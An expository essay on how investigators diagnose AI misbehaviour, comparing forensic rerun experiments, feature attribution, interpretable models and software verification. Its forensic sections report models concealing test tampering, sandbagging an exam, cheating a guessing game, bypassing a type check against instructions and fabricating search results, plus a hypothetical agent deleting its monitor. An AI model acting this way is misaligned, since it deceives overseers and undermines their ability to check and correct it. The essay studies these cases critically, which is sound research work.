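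The investigator mainly needs to distinguish between causes that call for different responses. Whether the agent misread a file name or a code comment matters little if the approval filter would stop both errors. But confusing a mistake with deliberate subversion would lead the company either to severely restrict a useful model or to leave a dangerous one with weak safeguards. *How to Design Environments for Understanding Model Motives* predicts that people will under-react while the motive remains unclear.

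### The forensic procedure

An investigator begins by reproducing the behaviour. This requires at least the full transcript and a copy of the files as they were at the time. Even then, the agent may have used live services that have since changed, and another language model may have to simulate their responses. Models also generate text partly at random, which *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) lists as a fundamental limit on reconstruction. The investigator therefore measures how often the behaviour recurs, as a programmer does with a bug that depends on the timing of two processes. If an agent misbehaves in one run in a thousand, the investigator needs about 3,000 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once.

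*Why Did My Model Do That?* (Singh, Kroiz and colleagues, 2026) works through the later steps on several open models. In one case, DeepSeek R1 took an easy maths test and found a note in which "another instance" of itself explained that it had made the questions too easy so that nobody could properly assess models for use in autonomous weapons. When asked afterwards whether it had noticed anything suspicious, R1 answered no in 46.9 percent of runs.

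The investigator lists rival explanations before testing any. R1 might have left out the tampering because it objects to autonomous weapons or because it was siding with the earlier instance of itself. Or it might have thought the question did not cover the note, in which case it was not hiding anything. To check this last explanation, Singh and colleagues changed the note to say that the earlier instance had tampered with the test for fun. R1 then concealed the tampering in only 1 of 86 runs, so it evidently understood that the question covered the note.

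The list of possible explanations should include innocent ones even when the behaviour looks damning. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* gives ten cases of alarming behaviour that turned out to have innocent explanations. In one, Claude Opus 4.5 made up web search results after the real ones contained planted defamatory claims about Anthropic. It took the claims for an attempt to hijack its instructions, which it had been trained to ignore. The cases were selected to make a point, so they do not show how often alarming behaviour is innocent.

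Reading a model's written reasoning adds explanations that an investigator might not think of. For example, R1 often wrote that it was the same model as the note's author and therefore shared that author's values. Researchers disagree about how reliably such text reflects a model's reasons, but at this stage it only has to suggest a hypothesis to test.

The investigator can also ask the model follow-up questions. In another case, Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, was asked to improve a fundraising email to investors. It found that the company's main client used the product to surveil a population, and in 65 percent of runs it warned the investors. Singh and colleagues asked the model in 70 of these runs whether it had done so to protect the investors or to hold the company to account. It answered all 70 times that it was to protect them. This fits the finding that the model gave warnings in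 88 percent of runs when writing to the company's board but in 11 percent when writing to landlords.

Kimi's explanations were less reliable about which motive mattered most. When it had to justify its edits, it mentioned protecting investors more often than ethical concerns. But removing the ethical problem from the documents cut the rate of warnings from 65 to 35 percent, while removing the risk to investors cut it only to 54 percent. Answers can also depend on how the investigator frames the question. A related model, Kimi K2 Thinking, cheated in a guessing game by reading a file that contained the answer. It called this legitimate 80 percent of the time when asked about its own conduct, but never when the same conduct was presented as somebody else's. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) points out that a model's later answer does not establish what it believed when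 it gave an earlier one.

Stronger evidence comes from editing the prompt or transcript, running the model again and comparing how often the behavior occurs. When Singh and colleagues attributed the tampering to a whistleblowing employee instead of an earlier instance, R1's rate of concealment fell from 46.9 to 7.4 percent. Other models changed much less. R1 expressed doubt about the note at similar rates in both versions, 12.2 and 16.6 percent, so greater trust in a note from itself probably doesn't explain the difference.

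They also tested the written reasoning by resampling, or running the model again from a chosen point in a transcript. Whenever R1 wrote a sentence that relied on the identity of the note's author, they discarded it and had the model write another. Concealment fell to 33.0 percent, so those sentences contributed to the behaviour, but removing them had only about a third of the effect of changing the author. Most of the influence of the author's identity may not have come through the sentences that mentioned it.

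Edits can mislead. Moving the surveillance company from Myanmar to Sweden at first only lowered the rate of Kimi's warnings from 65 to 59 percent. After the researchers removed several stronger reasons for a warning, the same change lowered the rate from 19 to 3 percent. In the guessing game, they changed the wording from a serious assessment to a casual game to test whether the stakes mattered. Cheating fell from 76.8 to 56.5 percent, but the new wording also led the model to treat the task as a puzzle with a hidden trick, which probably encouraged cheating.

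### A worked comparison

Suppose an agent deletes its monitoring script after a user asks it to speed up a server. The investigator restarts the agent from the user's message 200 times, then does the same with two edited versions. One replaces the request for speed with a general request to tidy the server. The other keeps the request but replaces the monitoring script with an equally slow script that records disk usage. The agent has to write everything after the edit afresh, since its old reasoning would still refer to what the investigator removed. The invented results are as follows:

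| Version | Deletions in 200 runs | Rate | Drop from original (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84 | 42% | n/a |
| No request for speed | 30 | 15% | 27 points (19 to 35) |
| Disk-usage script | 78 | 39% | 3 points (−7 to 13) |

The intervals come from the usual approximation for the difference between two proportions,

$$(p_1 - p_2) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

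where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the rates and $n_1$ and $n_2$ the numbers of runs.

The request for speed clearly contributes to the deletions, but this does not show that the agent made an innocent mistake. An agent looking for an excuse to remove its monitor would also delete it less often without the request. The disk-usage version is more informative because an agent that wants to escape monitoring should delete the disk-usage script less often than the monitoring script, while an agent that only wants speed should treat them alike. The small drop favours the innocent explanation, but given the interval, monitoring could still account for up to 13 of the original 42 points. Narrowing the interval to three points either side would take about 2,050 runs of each version.

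These results would justify installing the approval filter, but not telling the company that the agent has no tendency to evade monitoring. The intervals also reflect only chance variation between runs, not the possibility that an edit changed more than the investigator intended or that the agent behaves differently on other tasks.

### A shortcut by Kimi K2 Thinking

*Model Forensics: Investigating Whether Concerning Behavior Reflects Misalignment* (2026) is the main paper on this procedure. It appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning under its earlier title, *Model Incrimination*. The paper studies six situations in which models behave in concerning ways. The researchers read the models' written reasoning to form hypotheses and test them, mainly by changing the environment. Since nobody knows the true reason for a model's action, they look for independent experiments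 that support the same conclusion.

In one of the six, Kimi K2 Thinking has to add an automatic type check to a software library and commit a new file. (A type check looks for places where code uses the wrong kind of data.) The library already contains many type errors, so the check blocks the commit. Kimi can either fix them all or violate its instructions by bypassing the check. It bypasses the check in 13 percent of runs. In its reasoning, it often remarks that fixing the errors would be a lot of work.

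If Kimi takes the shortcut to avoid work, it should do so less often when there are fewer errors to fix. When the researchers reduced the number of errors, the rate of shortcuts fell smoothly. If Kimi had instead misunderstood the task and thought it should leave the errors alone, it should sometimes have recommended leaving them when asked about the situation as an outside observer, but it never did. The researchers concluded that Kimi has a real disposition to avoid effort.

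They then tested whether Kimi knew that the user would disapprove. A model that knew this might try to hide what it had done, so they let Kimi choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. Kimi did not choose the narrow review more often after taking the shortcut than after doing the job properly. The researchers acknowledge that this is weaker evidence. Kimi may have suspected a test, misunderstood the choice, or been willing to take a shortcut but not to cover it up. A company could probably fix this particular failure without settling the question, since a rule that rejects any commit that bypasses the check would remove the shortcut whether or not Kimi knew.

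### Objections and replies

Critics object that partial evidence can support several explanations, and a dispute over OpenAI's model o3 shows how serious this problem can be. In a test that Singh and colleagues adapted from earlier work, a model takes a maths exam and reads in the documentation that the developers will not deploy it and will erase its knowledge of arithmetic if it scores above 50 percent. DeepSeek R1 and o3 both sometimes failed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. R1's reasoning suggested that it took the passage as a hint that the user wanted a low score. When the researchers made clear by other means that the user did not want one, sandbagging largely disappeared in both models. The researchers concluded that confusion explained nearly all of the sandbagging.

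A researcher who had worked on an earlier study of o3 disagreed in the comments. He argued that some combination of edits will make almost any misbehaviour disappear, so its disappearance proves little. One of the post's authors regretted how strongly it had stated its conclusion about o3. He asked to see results from prompts that did not mention deployment in the user's request, since that mention was the supposed source of confusion. The critic provided results showing that, with many of these prompts, o3 still sandbagged when a high score threatened its deployment or its knowledge, but not when the consequences were unrelated. The author accepted that this answered his objection to the earlier evidence. He still defended the edits because he had designed them for R1 and applied them to o3 unchanged, so he had not searched for a combination that worked.

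The dispute moved forward because somebody found an experiment for which the two explanations predicted different results, which is how the procedure should work. But this required a critic who knew o3 in unusual detail and had many earlier experiments to draw on. A company investigating a new incident may have neither advantage. *Research Agenda Interpretive Debate* treats the possibility that such investigations never converge as a problem in its own right, and proposes a structured debate between interpretations.

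Another objection is that models may not believe claims placed in their context, including those in edited transcripts. OpenAI researchers studying whether models seek reward from graders argue that experiments of this kind therefore cannot give reliable measurements. They instead train copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks that present the claim as true. This may produce firmer beliefs, but the investigator is then studying a retrained copy rather than the model that misbehaved.

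Investigators can also check whether a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects the result. In the surveillance case, Kimi gave warnings at nearly the same rate whether or not it mentioned a possible test. One commenter pointed out that it might always have suspected a test and only sometimes mentioned it. Small edits to a real transcript are probably safer than invented scenarios, because the model still reads mostly what it read during the incident.

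The most worrying objection is that an investigator who gives up on full understanding may miss deliberate deception. A forensic investigation begins when somebody notices a harmful action, and a capable deceptive model could act only where its behaviour had an innocent explanation. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether a blue team could identify which of five models a red team had trained to underperform under certain conditions. The blue team could not do so reliably. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that judging methods by their scores on tasks makes this problem worse, because it favours methods that beat simple alternatives over those that produce understanding.

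Taylor and colleagues' result also counts against other approaches, since the blue team could examine the models' internals and retrain them too. Nobody can yet offer a full account of a large model instead, and the pragmatists do not ask everyone to stop looking for one. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that a weaker investigator can still learn a good deal about a stronger model by observing how it behaves in many altered situations, though it does not expect this to work on a superintelligence. It also concedes that the procedure depends on readable written reasoning to suggest what to test. If future models reason in a form people cannot read, investigators will need another source of hypotheses.

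## The case against explanations made after the fact

Rerunning a model hundreds of times on edited transcripts takes effort, so many people who want to know why a model gave an answer use quicker tools. These tools take a trained model and one input, and score each part of the input. Critics of post-hoc explanation began with these tools, arguing that the scores look like a diagnosis but often don't help an engineer decide what to change.

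### How feature attribution works

Feature attribution methods score each part of the input by its contribution to the output. "Feature" here means an input such as a pixel, a word or a loan applicant's income, rather than a pattern in the network's activations.

The oldest approach uses gradients. If $f(x)$ is the strength of the network's output and $x_i$ is one number in the input, then $\partial f / \partial x_i$ measures how fast the output changes when $x_i$ changes slightly. For the linear function $f = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the gradients are $w_1$ and $w_2$, which describe the function completely. Colouring each pixel of an image by the size of its gradient produces a saliency map. In a language model, each token enters the network as a list of numbers, and the method combines the gradients for those numbers into one score per token.

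Gradients mislead when the output has levelled off. If a spam filter is already certain after three suspicious words, a slight change to any of them makes no difference, so all three gradients are near zero even though the words caused the verdict. Integrated gradients deals with this by adding up gradients along a path to the input $x$ from a baseline $x'$, which represents the absence of information (a black image, for example):

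$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Shapley values come from a method that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Let $N$ be the set of $n$ inputs, and let $v(S)$ be the output when the inputs in $S$ keep their actual values and the others take baseline values. The score of input $i$ is

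$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The Shapley value of input $i$ is the average change in the network's output from adding that input, taken over every order in which the inputs can be added. The popular SHAP software estimates these values, usually drawing replacements for missing inputs from the training data. Another common tool, LIME, fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on slightly altered copies of the input and reports the linear model's coefficients.

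Integrated gradients and Shapley values are both complete, meaning their scores add up to the difference between the actual and baseline outputs. This appeals to anyone who wants a full account of an answer.

### Two faults with the same scores

Suppose a customer-service assistant wrongly promises a refund. Its prompt contains an outdated policy page ($x_1 = 1$) and an old example conversation ($x_2 = 1$), and either alone triggers the promise. Whether the assistant makes the promise is then $f = x_1 \text{ OR } x_2$, and the baseline is a prompt with neither passage, $(0, 0)$.

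There are two orders in which to add the passages. If the policy page comes first, it raises $f$ from 0 to 1 and the conversation adds nothing. In the other order, the conversation gets all the credit. Each passage therefore has a Shapley value of (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. Integrated gradients needs a smooth function, so write OR as $x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$. The gradient for $x_1$ is $1 - x_2$, and along the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) it averages

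$$\int_0^1 (1-\alpha)\,d\alpha = 0.5$$

By symmetry, $x_2$ also gets 0.5.

An engineer might conclude that the policy page is half responsible and delete it, but the assistant would still promise refunds because the conversation alone is enough to make it do so. Deleting only the conversation would also fail, because the policy page is enough too. The plain gradient at (1, 1) is zero for both passages, which correctly predicts that changing one of them slightly does nothing but doesn't show that deleting both would stop the promises.

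Now suppose the fault needs both passages, so that $f = x_1 \text{ AND } x_2$. The scores are again 0.5 each, but deleting either passage now stops the promise.

| Passages in the prompt | Either is enough (OR) | Both are needed (AND) |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Promise | Promise |
| Policy page only | Promise | No promise |
| Conversation only | Promise | No promise |
| Neither | No promise | No promise |
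| Score of each passage | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The scores are correct by their own definition in both cases, but they don't distinguish between two faults that need different repairs. Running the assistant three more times would distinguish them.

### Saliency maps of untrained networks

A more basic problem is that some attribution methods produce maps that depend little on what the network has learned. If a map explains that learning, it should change when the learning is destroyed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing the parameters of image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputing the maps. The maps from plain gradients changed, but guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced almost the same maps however much of the network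 was randomised. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the objects in a picture without any training.

In the integrated gradients map, the outline of a bird was still visible after the researchers randomised several blocks of layers, but the signs of the scores no longer matched the original ones. Someone judging the map by eye could easily have missed this change.

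In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks could only memorise their training images, and they did no better than chance on new ones. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network were recognising it.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of the randomisation test depend on the task. Guided backpropagation passed when the images contained several objects and only one determined the label. When an image shows a single object on a plain background, there may be little else for a map to highlight. Failing the original test is therefore a reason to suspect a method, but passing it is weak evidence that its maps are faithful.

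### Disagreement between methods

People often run several explanation methods on the same case. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 84 percent of whom had often seen methods disagree. The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME, a version of SHAP, plain gradients and integrated gradients, on models trained on four datasets.

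Krishna and colleagues compared the 11 words that each method ranked highest for a network that sorts news sentences by topic. For most pairs of methods, fewer than one in ten of these words held the same position in both rankings. On images, agreement depended on whether the methods scored whole regions or single pixels. LIME and SHAP, which scored regions, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while integrated gradients and another gradient method, which scored pixels, had a correlation of 0.001. When the team asked practitioners how they chose between conflicting explanations, 86 percent of the answers amounted to an arbitrary rule, such as using a favourite method, or to not knowing.

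Some disagreement between methods is harmless because they measure different things. In the refund example, the gradient is 0 for each passage and the Shapley value is 0.5. But both are presented as the importance of each input, so a user who wants to know what to delete can't tell from the scores which method to rely on.

### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024) that the refund example is not an isolated case. Their proof covers every method that is both complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is linear in this sense if, when a model adds up a separate function of each input, each input's score depends only on that input's function.

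Suppose a user wants to know how the output responds when one input moves within some range around its present value. For example, would a higher income raise or lower a loan applicant's chances? The user sees only the scores and has to choose between two answers. Sensitivity is the probability of recognising the second answer when it is true, and specificity the probability of recognising the first, each in the worst case over all possible models. The main theorem states that

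$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Someone who ignored the scores and tossed a coin would do as well.

A model $f$ with one input shows why. If the baseline is 0 and the actual input is 1, completeness forces the score to equal $f(1) - f(0)$. That score is zero for both $f(x) = x(1-x)$ and $f(x) = x(x-1)$, but raising the input slightly above 1 lowers the first model's output and raises the second's. The score depends on the model's output at a distant baseline, while the user is asking how the model behaves near the actual input. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any local behaviour and any score, some model has both.

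The theorem makes two assumptions. The first is that the input can vary continuously over the range in question and the baseline extends beyond that range. The second is that the set of possible models is rich enough to combine any local behaviour with simple piecewise-linear behaviour elsewhere, which is true of neural networks of moderate size.

The theorem doesn't cover plain gradients, because they are not complete, and the same paper proves that they reliably show whether the output responds to a sufficiently small change. On linear models, all the common methods give the right answer. The theorem also doesn't cover replacing an input with the baseline itself, which is closer to deleting a passage from a prompt, although the OR and AND faults show that the scores can fail there too. Because the theorem concerns the worst case, it doesn't show whether training tends to produce networks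 on which the scores happen to work.

Bilodeau and colleagues tested explanation methods on small trained networks, using eight standard datasets. They used each method to predict whether raising an input would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to chance.

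*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for individual inputs fail even on very simple functions with a single group of correlated inputs. It also proves that scores for groups of inputs can succeed. In the refund example, a score for the two passages together would have pointed to the right repair.

### Attribution on large language models

Nearly all of these experiments used models that are tiny by today's standards. The theorem also applies to larger networks, since they can represent more functions, but there is much less evidence about how often attribution misleads people who use models with billions of parameters. Researchers are still developing the methods and the tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes recent work adapting attribution to models that generate text one token at a time, where each token of the answer is a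 separate output to explain.

Nobody can compute exact Shapley values for a prompt of a thousand tokens, because even thirty tokens have about a billion subsets. The software has to sample subsets or group the tokens. Scores for single tokens also miss relations between tokens. In Sun's fact-checking example, the name "Rodney" in a claim matters because it matches the same name in the evidence. Some newer methods therefore score pairs of tokens or longer spans. Researchers have also tried to infer importance from attention weights, which led to a dispute that Barez and colleagues compare to the earlier one over saliency maps.

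The choice of baseline is another difficulty. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, point out that an ordinary language model never learns to treat a list of zeros or a padding token as missing information. If replacing a token with one of these changes the output, the cause may be the strange input rather than the loss of the original token. They also object that the features a sparse autoencoder finds may not be the ones the network computes with.

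Deleting a whole sentence and rerunning the model avoids much of this problem, because what remains is usually normal text. It also fits Bilodeau and colleagues' proposal to define the question precisely and then query the model directly. They calculate how many runs this takes for a model whose output cannot change faster than its inputs. By their formula, five runs give a 92 percent chance of detecting whether a 5 percent change in one input can move the output by 1 percent. If ten inputs may all change together, the same test takes roughly 20,000 runs.

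That makes attribution defensible as a way to choose what to test. An investigator with a prompt of 200 paragraphs could use gradients to pick ten that may have caused the failure, then delete them singly and in combination. The deletions would provide the evidence, so poor scores would waste some runs or miss a cause but would not lead to a false diagnosis. The pragmatists' experiments work in much the same way, except that they use the model's written reasoning to choose what to test.

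### Rudin's case for interpretable models

A more radical response is to stop using models that need separate explanations. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that a post-hoc explanation is a second model that approximates the first. A perfect match would make the original unnecessary, but an explanation that matches 90 percent of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the user doesn't know which ones.

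A model that accurately imitates another model's outputs can still misdescribe how that model calculates them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary system that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that race is correlated with age and criminal history, so a model that uses race can imitate one that does not use it. COMPAS may be unfair in other ways, but the linear model could not establish which factors COMPAS uses.

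Saliency maps have a different fault, in her view, because they show which part of an image a network uses but not what it does with that part. In one of her illustrations, the map of evidence that a picture shows a Siberian husky looks almost the same as the map of evidence that it shows a flute.

Rudin argues for using models simple enough for people to follow. She reports that three if-then rules, based only on age and number of past crimes, predict new arrests as accurately as COMPAS. A judge could check the rules by hand, and a programmer could debug them like any other short program. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries per defendant, so if clerks mistype 1 percent of entries, about 73 percent of forms will contain at least one error. The defendant has little chance of spotting the effect of such an error.

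Rudin rejects the common belief that simpler models must be less accurate when data is organised into meaningful columns, such as age or income. When she worked on predicting electrical failures in New York, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results helped the team find mistakes in the data, which led to larger improvements. According to *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), she has proposed banning black-box models from decisions that deeply affect people's lives unless the deployer can prove that no interpretable model is similarly accurate.

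Rudin's argument is strong for bail, credit and similar decisions, where a few columns of data contain most of the useful information. It is weaker against explanations that don't try to imitate the model. For example, the claim "Without this paragraph, the model would have answered correctly" can be exactly true even though it leaves out nearly everything the model does. Rudin's alternative also requires an interpretable model that can do the job. A hospital could probably replace a language model that predicts readmissions with a short list of rules, but nobody has such a list for writing software or answering open-ended medical questions.

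### Hendrycks and Hiscott on complex systems

For those tasks, the main alternative to post-hoc scores has been to reverse-engineer the network. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and the writer Laura Hiscott think this will probably fail too. Their 2025 essay for AI Frontiers, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, compares large networks to the weather. Meteorologists study pressure and temperature because they could never trace every molecule, and a network likewise has a huge number of parts that affect one another weakly and nonlinearly.

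Critics of explanations made after the fact mainly argue that a short explanation can't capture what a very large model does. The parameters of a leading model take up terabytes, while a paragraph that a person can keep in mind takes up about a kilobyte, a billionth as much. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, engineers could presumably build a far smaller model that did the same. A summary can preserve general patterns, but it has to leave out unusual cases, which are often the ones that matter for safety.

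They also point to the field's record up to May 2025. In one study of the language model BERT, the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron shared a clear pattern, which disappeared when the researchers switched datasets. Google DeepMind researchers spent months identifying the components that the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla used for one task, but those components performed worse when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott call the field's returns "roughly nonexistent".

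The compression argument is more convincing about whole models than about single failures. Nobody can summarise an operating system of ten million lines in a paragraph, but programmers regularly trace a crash to one line, because most of the others are irrelevant to it. Whether a network's failures are similarly confined to a small part of the network is an empirical question. The point about unusual cases is harder to answer, because circuits typically leave much of a behaviour unexplained.

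Hendrycks and Hiscott would start with representation engineering, a top-down method in which researchers find a pattern across many neurons that accompanies a property such as honesty, then use it to steer the model. Anthropic's researchers did something similar with Claude Sonnet 4.5. This can change a model's behaviour without anyone tracing a circuit, but the criticism of post-hoc methods still applies, because researchers extract the pattern from a finished model. Madsen and colleagues object that the result is only an estimate that varies with the procedure used to find it.

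### Language models that are interpretable by design

Madsen and colleagues work at the startup Guide Labs, which wants to bring something like Rudin's approach to language models. One of them, Julius Adebayo, led the 2018 sanity checks. They argue that post-hoc methods look for structure that training never created, and that developers should build that structure in during training.

Building models to be interpretable from the start has usually made them worse. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) surveys the main designs and their drawbacks. In a concept bottleneck, the network first predicts a list of concepts that people have named, then computes its answer from those alone, so any useful information missing from the list is lost. Later versions let some information bypass the concepts, which restores performance but leaves part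 of the answer unexplained. Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which consist of functions that people can plot as curves, take a lot of computation and often do worse than standard networks as they grow.

Guide Labs announced the largest test of the idea in *Steerling-8B* (2026), which describes a model with eight billion parameters. Most of it is a transformer, but its results pass through a layer of concepts before they reach the output. The score $\ell_y$ for a possible token $y$ is a sum:

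$$\ell_y = \sum_c \phi_c(y) + \rho(y)$$

Here $\phi_c(y)$ is the contribution of concept $c$, and $\rho(y)$ is whatever the concepts don't account for. The sum is exact because the final layer only adds. To train the model, the developers built a system that labelled more than a trillion tokens of text with about 33,000 concepts. Since they chose the concepts beforehand, explanations of different versions of the model can use the same vocabulary.

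By their measure, about 89 percent of the output passes through concepts after instruction tuning. This figure includes concepts that the model learned on its own and that have no label from the developers' list, so the share a person can read directly is smaller. Labels can also be incomplete. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender.

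Steerling generates text by filling in masked tokens, so it has learned to represent a missing token. That representation is a sensible baseline for integrated gradients, the method its developers use to score the prompt. But integrated gradients is still complete and linear, so a better baseline does not remove the problem that Bilodeau and colleagues identified.

On average benchmark scores, Steerling is slightly ahead of some models from 2023 and well behind later ones of similar size:

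| Model | Before instruction tuning (7 tests) | After instruction tuning (6 tests) |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Steerling's deficit against Llama 3, a model from 2024, grows from 8 points to 22 after instruction tuning. The developers of the other models used between 2 and 16 times as much computation, so the gap does not measure how much interpretability reduces performance. In a fairer comparison, Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without the concept layer. The layer made performance slightly worse, and this loss did not grow over a thousandfold range of computation. That is encouraging, but expecting the same of models many times Steerling's size is an extrapolation. Even the ordinary models in the table are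 far behind the best of late 2026, so a company that needs a leading coding agent cannot yet choose an interpretable one.

Steerling would save an investigator some work. In the case of the dangerous drug dose, the investigator could see which concepts contributed to the number and suppress the suspicious ones. But the transformer beneath the concept layer determines which concepts become active, and Madsen and colleagues do not claim that people can understand every part of it. If a concept for veterinary medicine had raised the dose, the investigator would still need post-hoc methods to find out why it was active for a human patient.

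## The case for the standards of ordinary software

If a conventional program had recommended the dangerous dose, the investigator could follow a routine that usually traces the failure to a line of code and then to whoever wrote it. For a few critical programs, engineers can also prove beforehand that certain failures will never happen. Some researchers think AI should meet the same standards wherever a failure could kill people.

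### From a crash to a test

A fragment of C from *seL4*, a paper first published in 2009 about an operating-system kernel of that name, is small enough to show the whole routine:

```
if (x < y) z = x / y; else z = y / x;
```

Both x and y are whole numbers. Imagine that a billing program contains this line and crashes one night on a file of 10,000 records. The engineers would typically work like this:

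1. Reproduce the crash by running the same version of the program on the same file.
2. Shrink the file. They run the program on each half, keep the half that still crashes it, and repeat. If a single record is to blame, about 14 rounds will find it. Say it has x = −1 and y = 0.
3. Follow the trace, which lists the functions that were running at the moment of the crash and the line each had reached. It leads to the fragment, where the program divided −1 by 0.
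4. Find the change that introduced the fault. Version control software keeps every earlier version, so the engineers test the middle one and halve the range each time. A thousand versions take about ten tests.
5. Fix the code and add the record to the tests that run after every later change.

The fourth step often also reveals the reason for the fault. Perhaps the programmer noted at the time that no customer ever has a zero balance. That assumption is a better candidate for the root cause than the missing check, because it also explains why the program would crash on x = 0 and y = −1, a case nobody has reported.

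The first two steps apply to language models, at least as comparisons of failure rates. The third mostly doesn't, because the core of a transformer fits into a few hundred lines of code with hardly any branches, so the same lines run whether the answer is right or wrong.

### Coverage

Engineers want to find such faults before customers do, so they measure coverage, which is how much of a program their tests have exercised. The simplest measures count the lines that ran and the branches the program took. The inputs (4, 2) and (8, 16) run every line of the fragment and take both branches, but as *seL4* points out, they reveal neither bug. Random inputs would hardly do better, because with 32-bit numbers only about one pair in 4.3 billion makes the fragment divide by zero.

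Aviation uses a stricter measure, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). According to Chilenski and Miller (1994), in *Applicability of modified condition/decision coverage to software testing*, it requires tests in which each condition independently affects the outcome of the decision it belongs to. Take an invented rule for deploying a jet's thrust reversers: the aircraft is on the ground and the throttle is idle, or a mechanic has switched on an override. Four tests are enough:

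| Test | On the ground | Throttle idle | Override | Deploy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the aircraft is on the ground, tests 1 and 3 only in the throttle, and tests 3 and 4 only in the override. If a programmer had typed "or" instead of "and", test 2 would fail. A decision with ten conditions usually needs 11 tests, while testing every combination would take 1,024.

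Hayhurst's *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* ties the rule to level A software under the aviation guidance DO-178B, meaning software whose failure could be catastrophic. Hayhurst and Veerhusen's *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* describes a survey in which many developers considered the cost exorbitant. Even this rule would miss the division bugs, because the fragment's only decision has one condition and the original two tests already satisfy the rule.

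### What a proof covers

Formal verification deals with all inputs at once. It starts from a specification, for example that the fragment never divides by zero. A tool can turn the code and this specification into two statements that must hold for all x and y:

$$x < y \;\Rightarrow\; y \neq 0 \qquad\qquad x \ge y \;\Rightarrow\; x \neq 0$$

Both are false, and the counterexamples are the two bugs. Now let the program return zero immediately if either number is zero. The divisions then run only when both numbers are nonzero, so each statement gains that as a premise:

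$$(x \neq 0 \wedge y \neq 0 \wedge x < y) \;\Rightarrow\; y \neq 0$$

$$(x \neq 0 \wedge y \neq 0 \wedge x \ge y) \;\Rightarrow\; x \neq 0$$

These are obviously true, and they cover all 18 billion billion pairs without anyone running the program.

The repaired program can still crash, because dividing the lowest 32-bit number, −2,147,483,648, by −1 gives a result one more than the highest, 2,147,483,647. The proof is valid, but the specification only mentioned division by zero. A worse problem may be that the branches are the wrong way round. If the programmer meant to divide the larger number by the smaller, the inputs 4 and 2 give 0 instead of 2, and no proof about crashes would reveal that. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) covers bugs like this, which violate the unwritten rules for how software should work, and notes that they rarely trigger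 the failures that automated tools detect.

### Twenty person-years for one kernel

The seL4 project used a much fuller specification, which describes how its kernel, about 8,700 lines of C, should respond to every request. A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with full privileges, so any bug in it can do arbitrary damage.

The proof relates states $s$ of the C program to states $\sigma$ of the specification through a correspondence $R$. In simplified form, it shows that

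$$R(\sigma, s) \,\wedge\, s \to s' \;\Rightarrow\; \exists\, \sigma' : \; \sigma \to \sigma' \,\wedge\, R(\sigma', s')$$

Whenever the program and the specification are in corresponding states and the program takes a step, the specification allows a step to a corresponding state. So if they start in corresponding states, they stay that way. The team showed this in two stages, with a more detailed specification in between. The second stage, which compared that specification with the C code, uncovered 160 bugs. Testing, early use and automated analysis had found only 16 of them.

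The proof took about 20 person-years, 9 of which went into tools and general groundwork and 11 into work specific to seL4. Designing and writing the kernel took about two and a half person-years. *seL4* estimates that a similar proof for another kernel would take six person-years. Later changes can also take a lot of work. One new feature that affected less than 5 percent of the code took about a person-year to re-verify.

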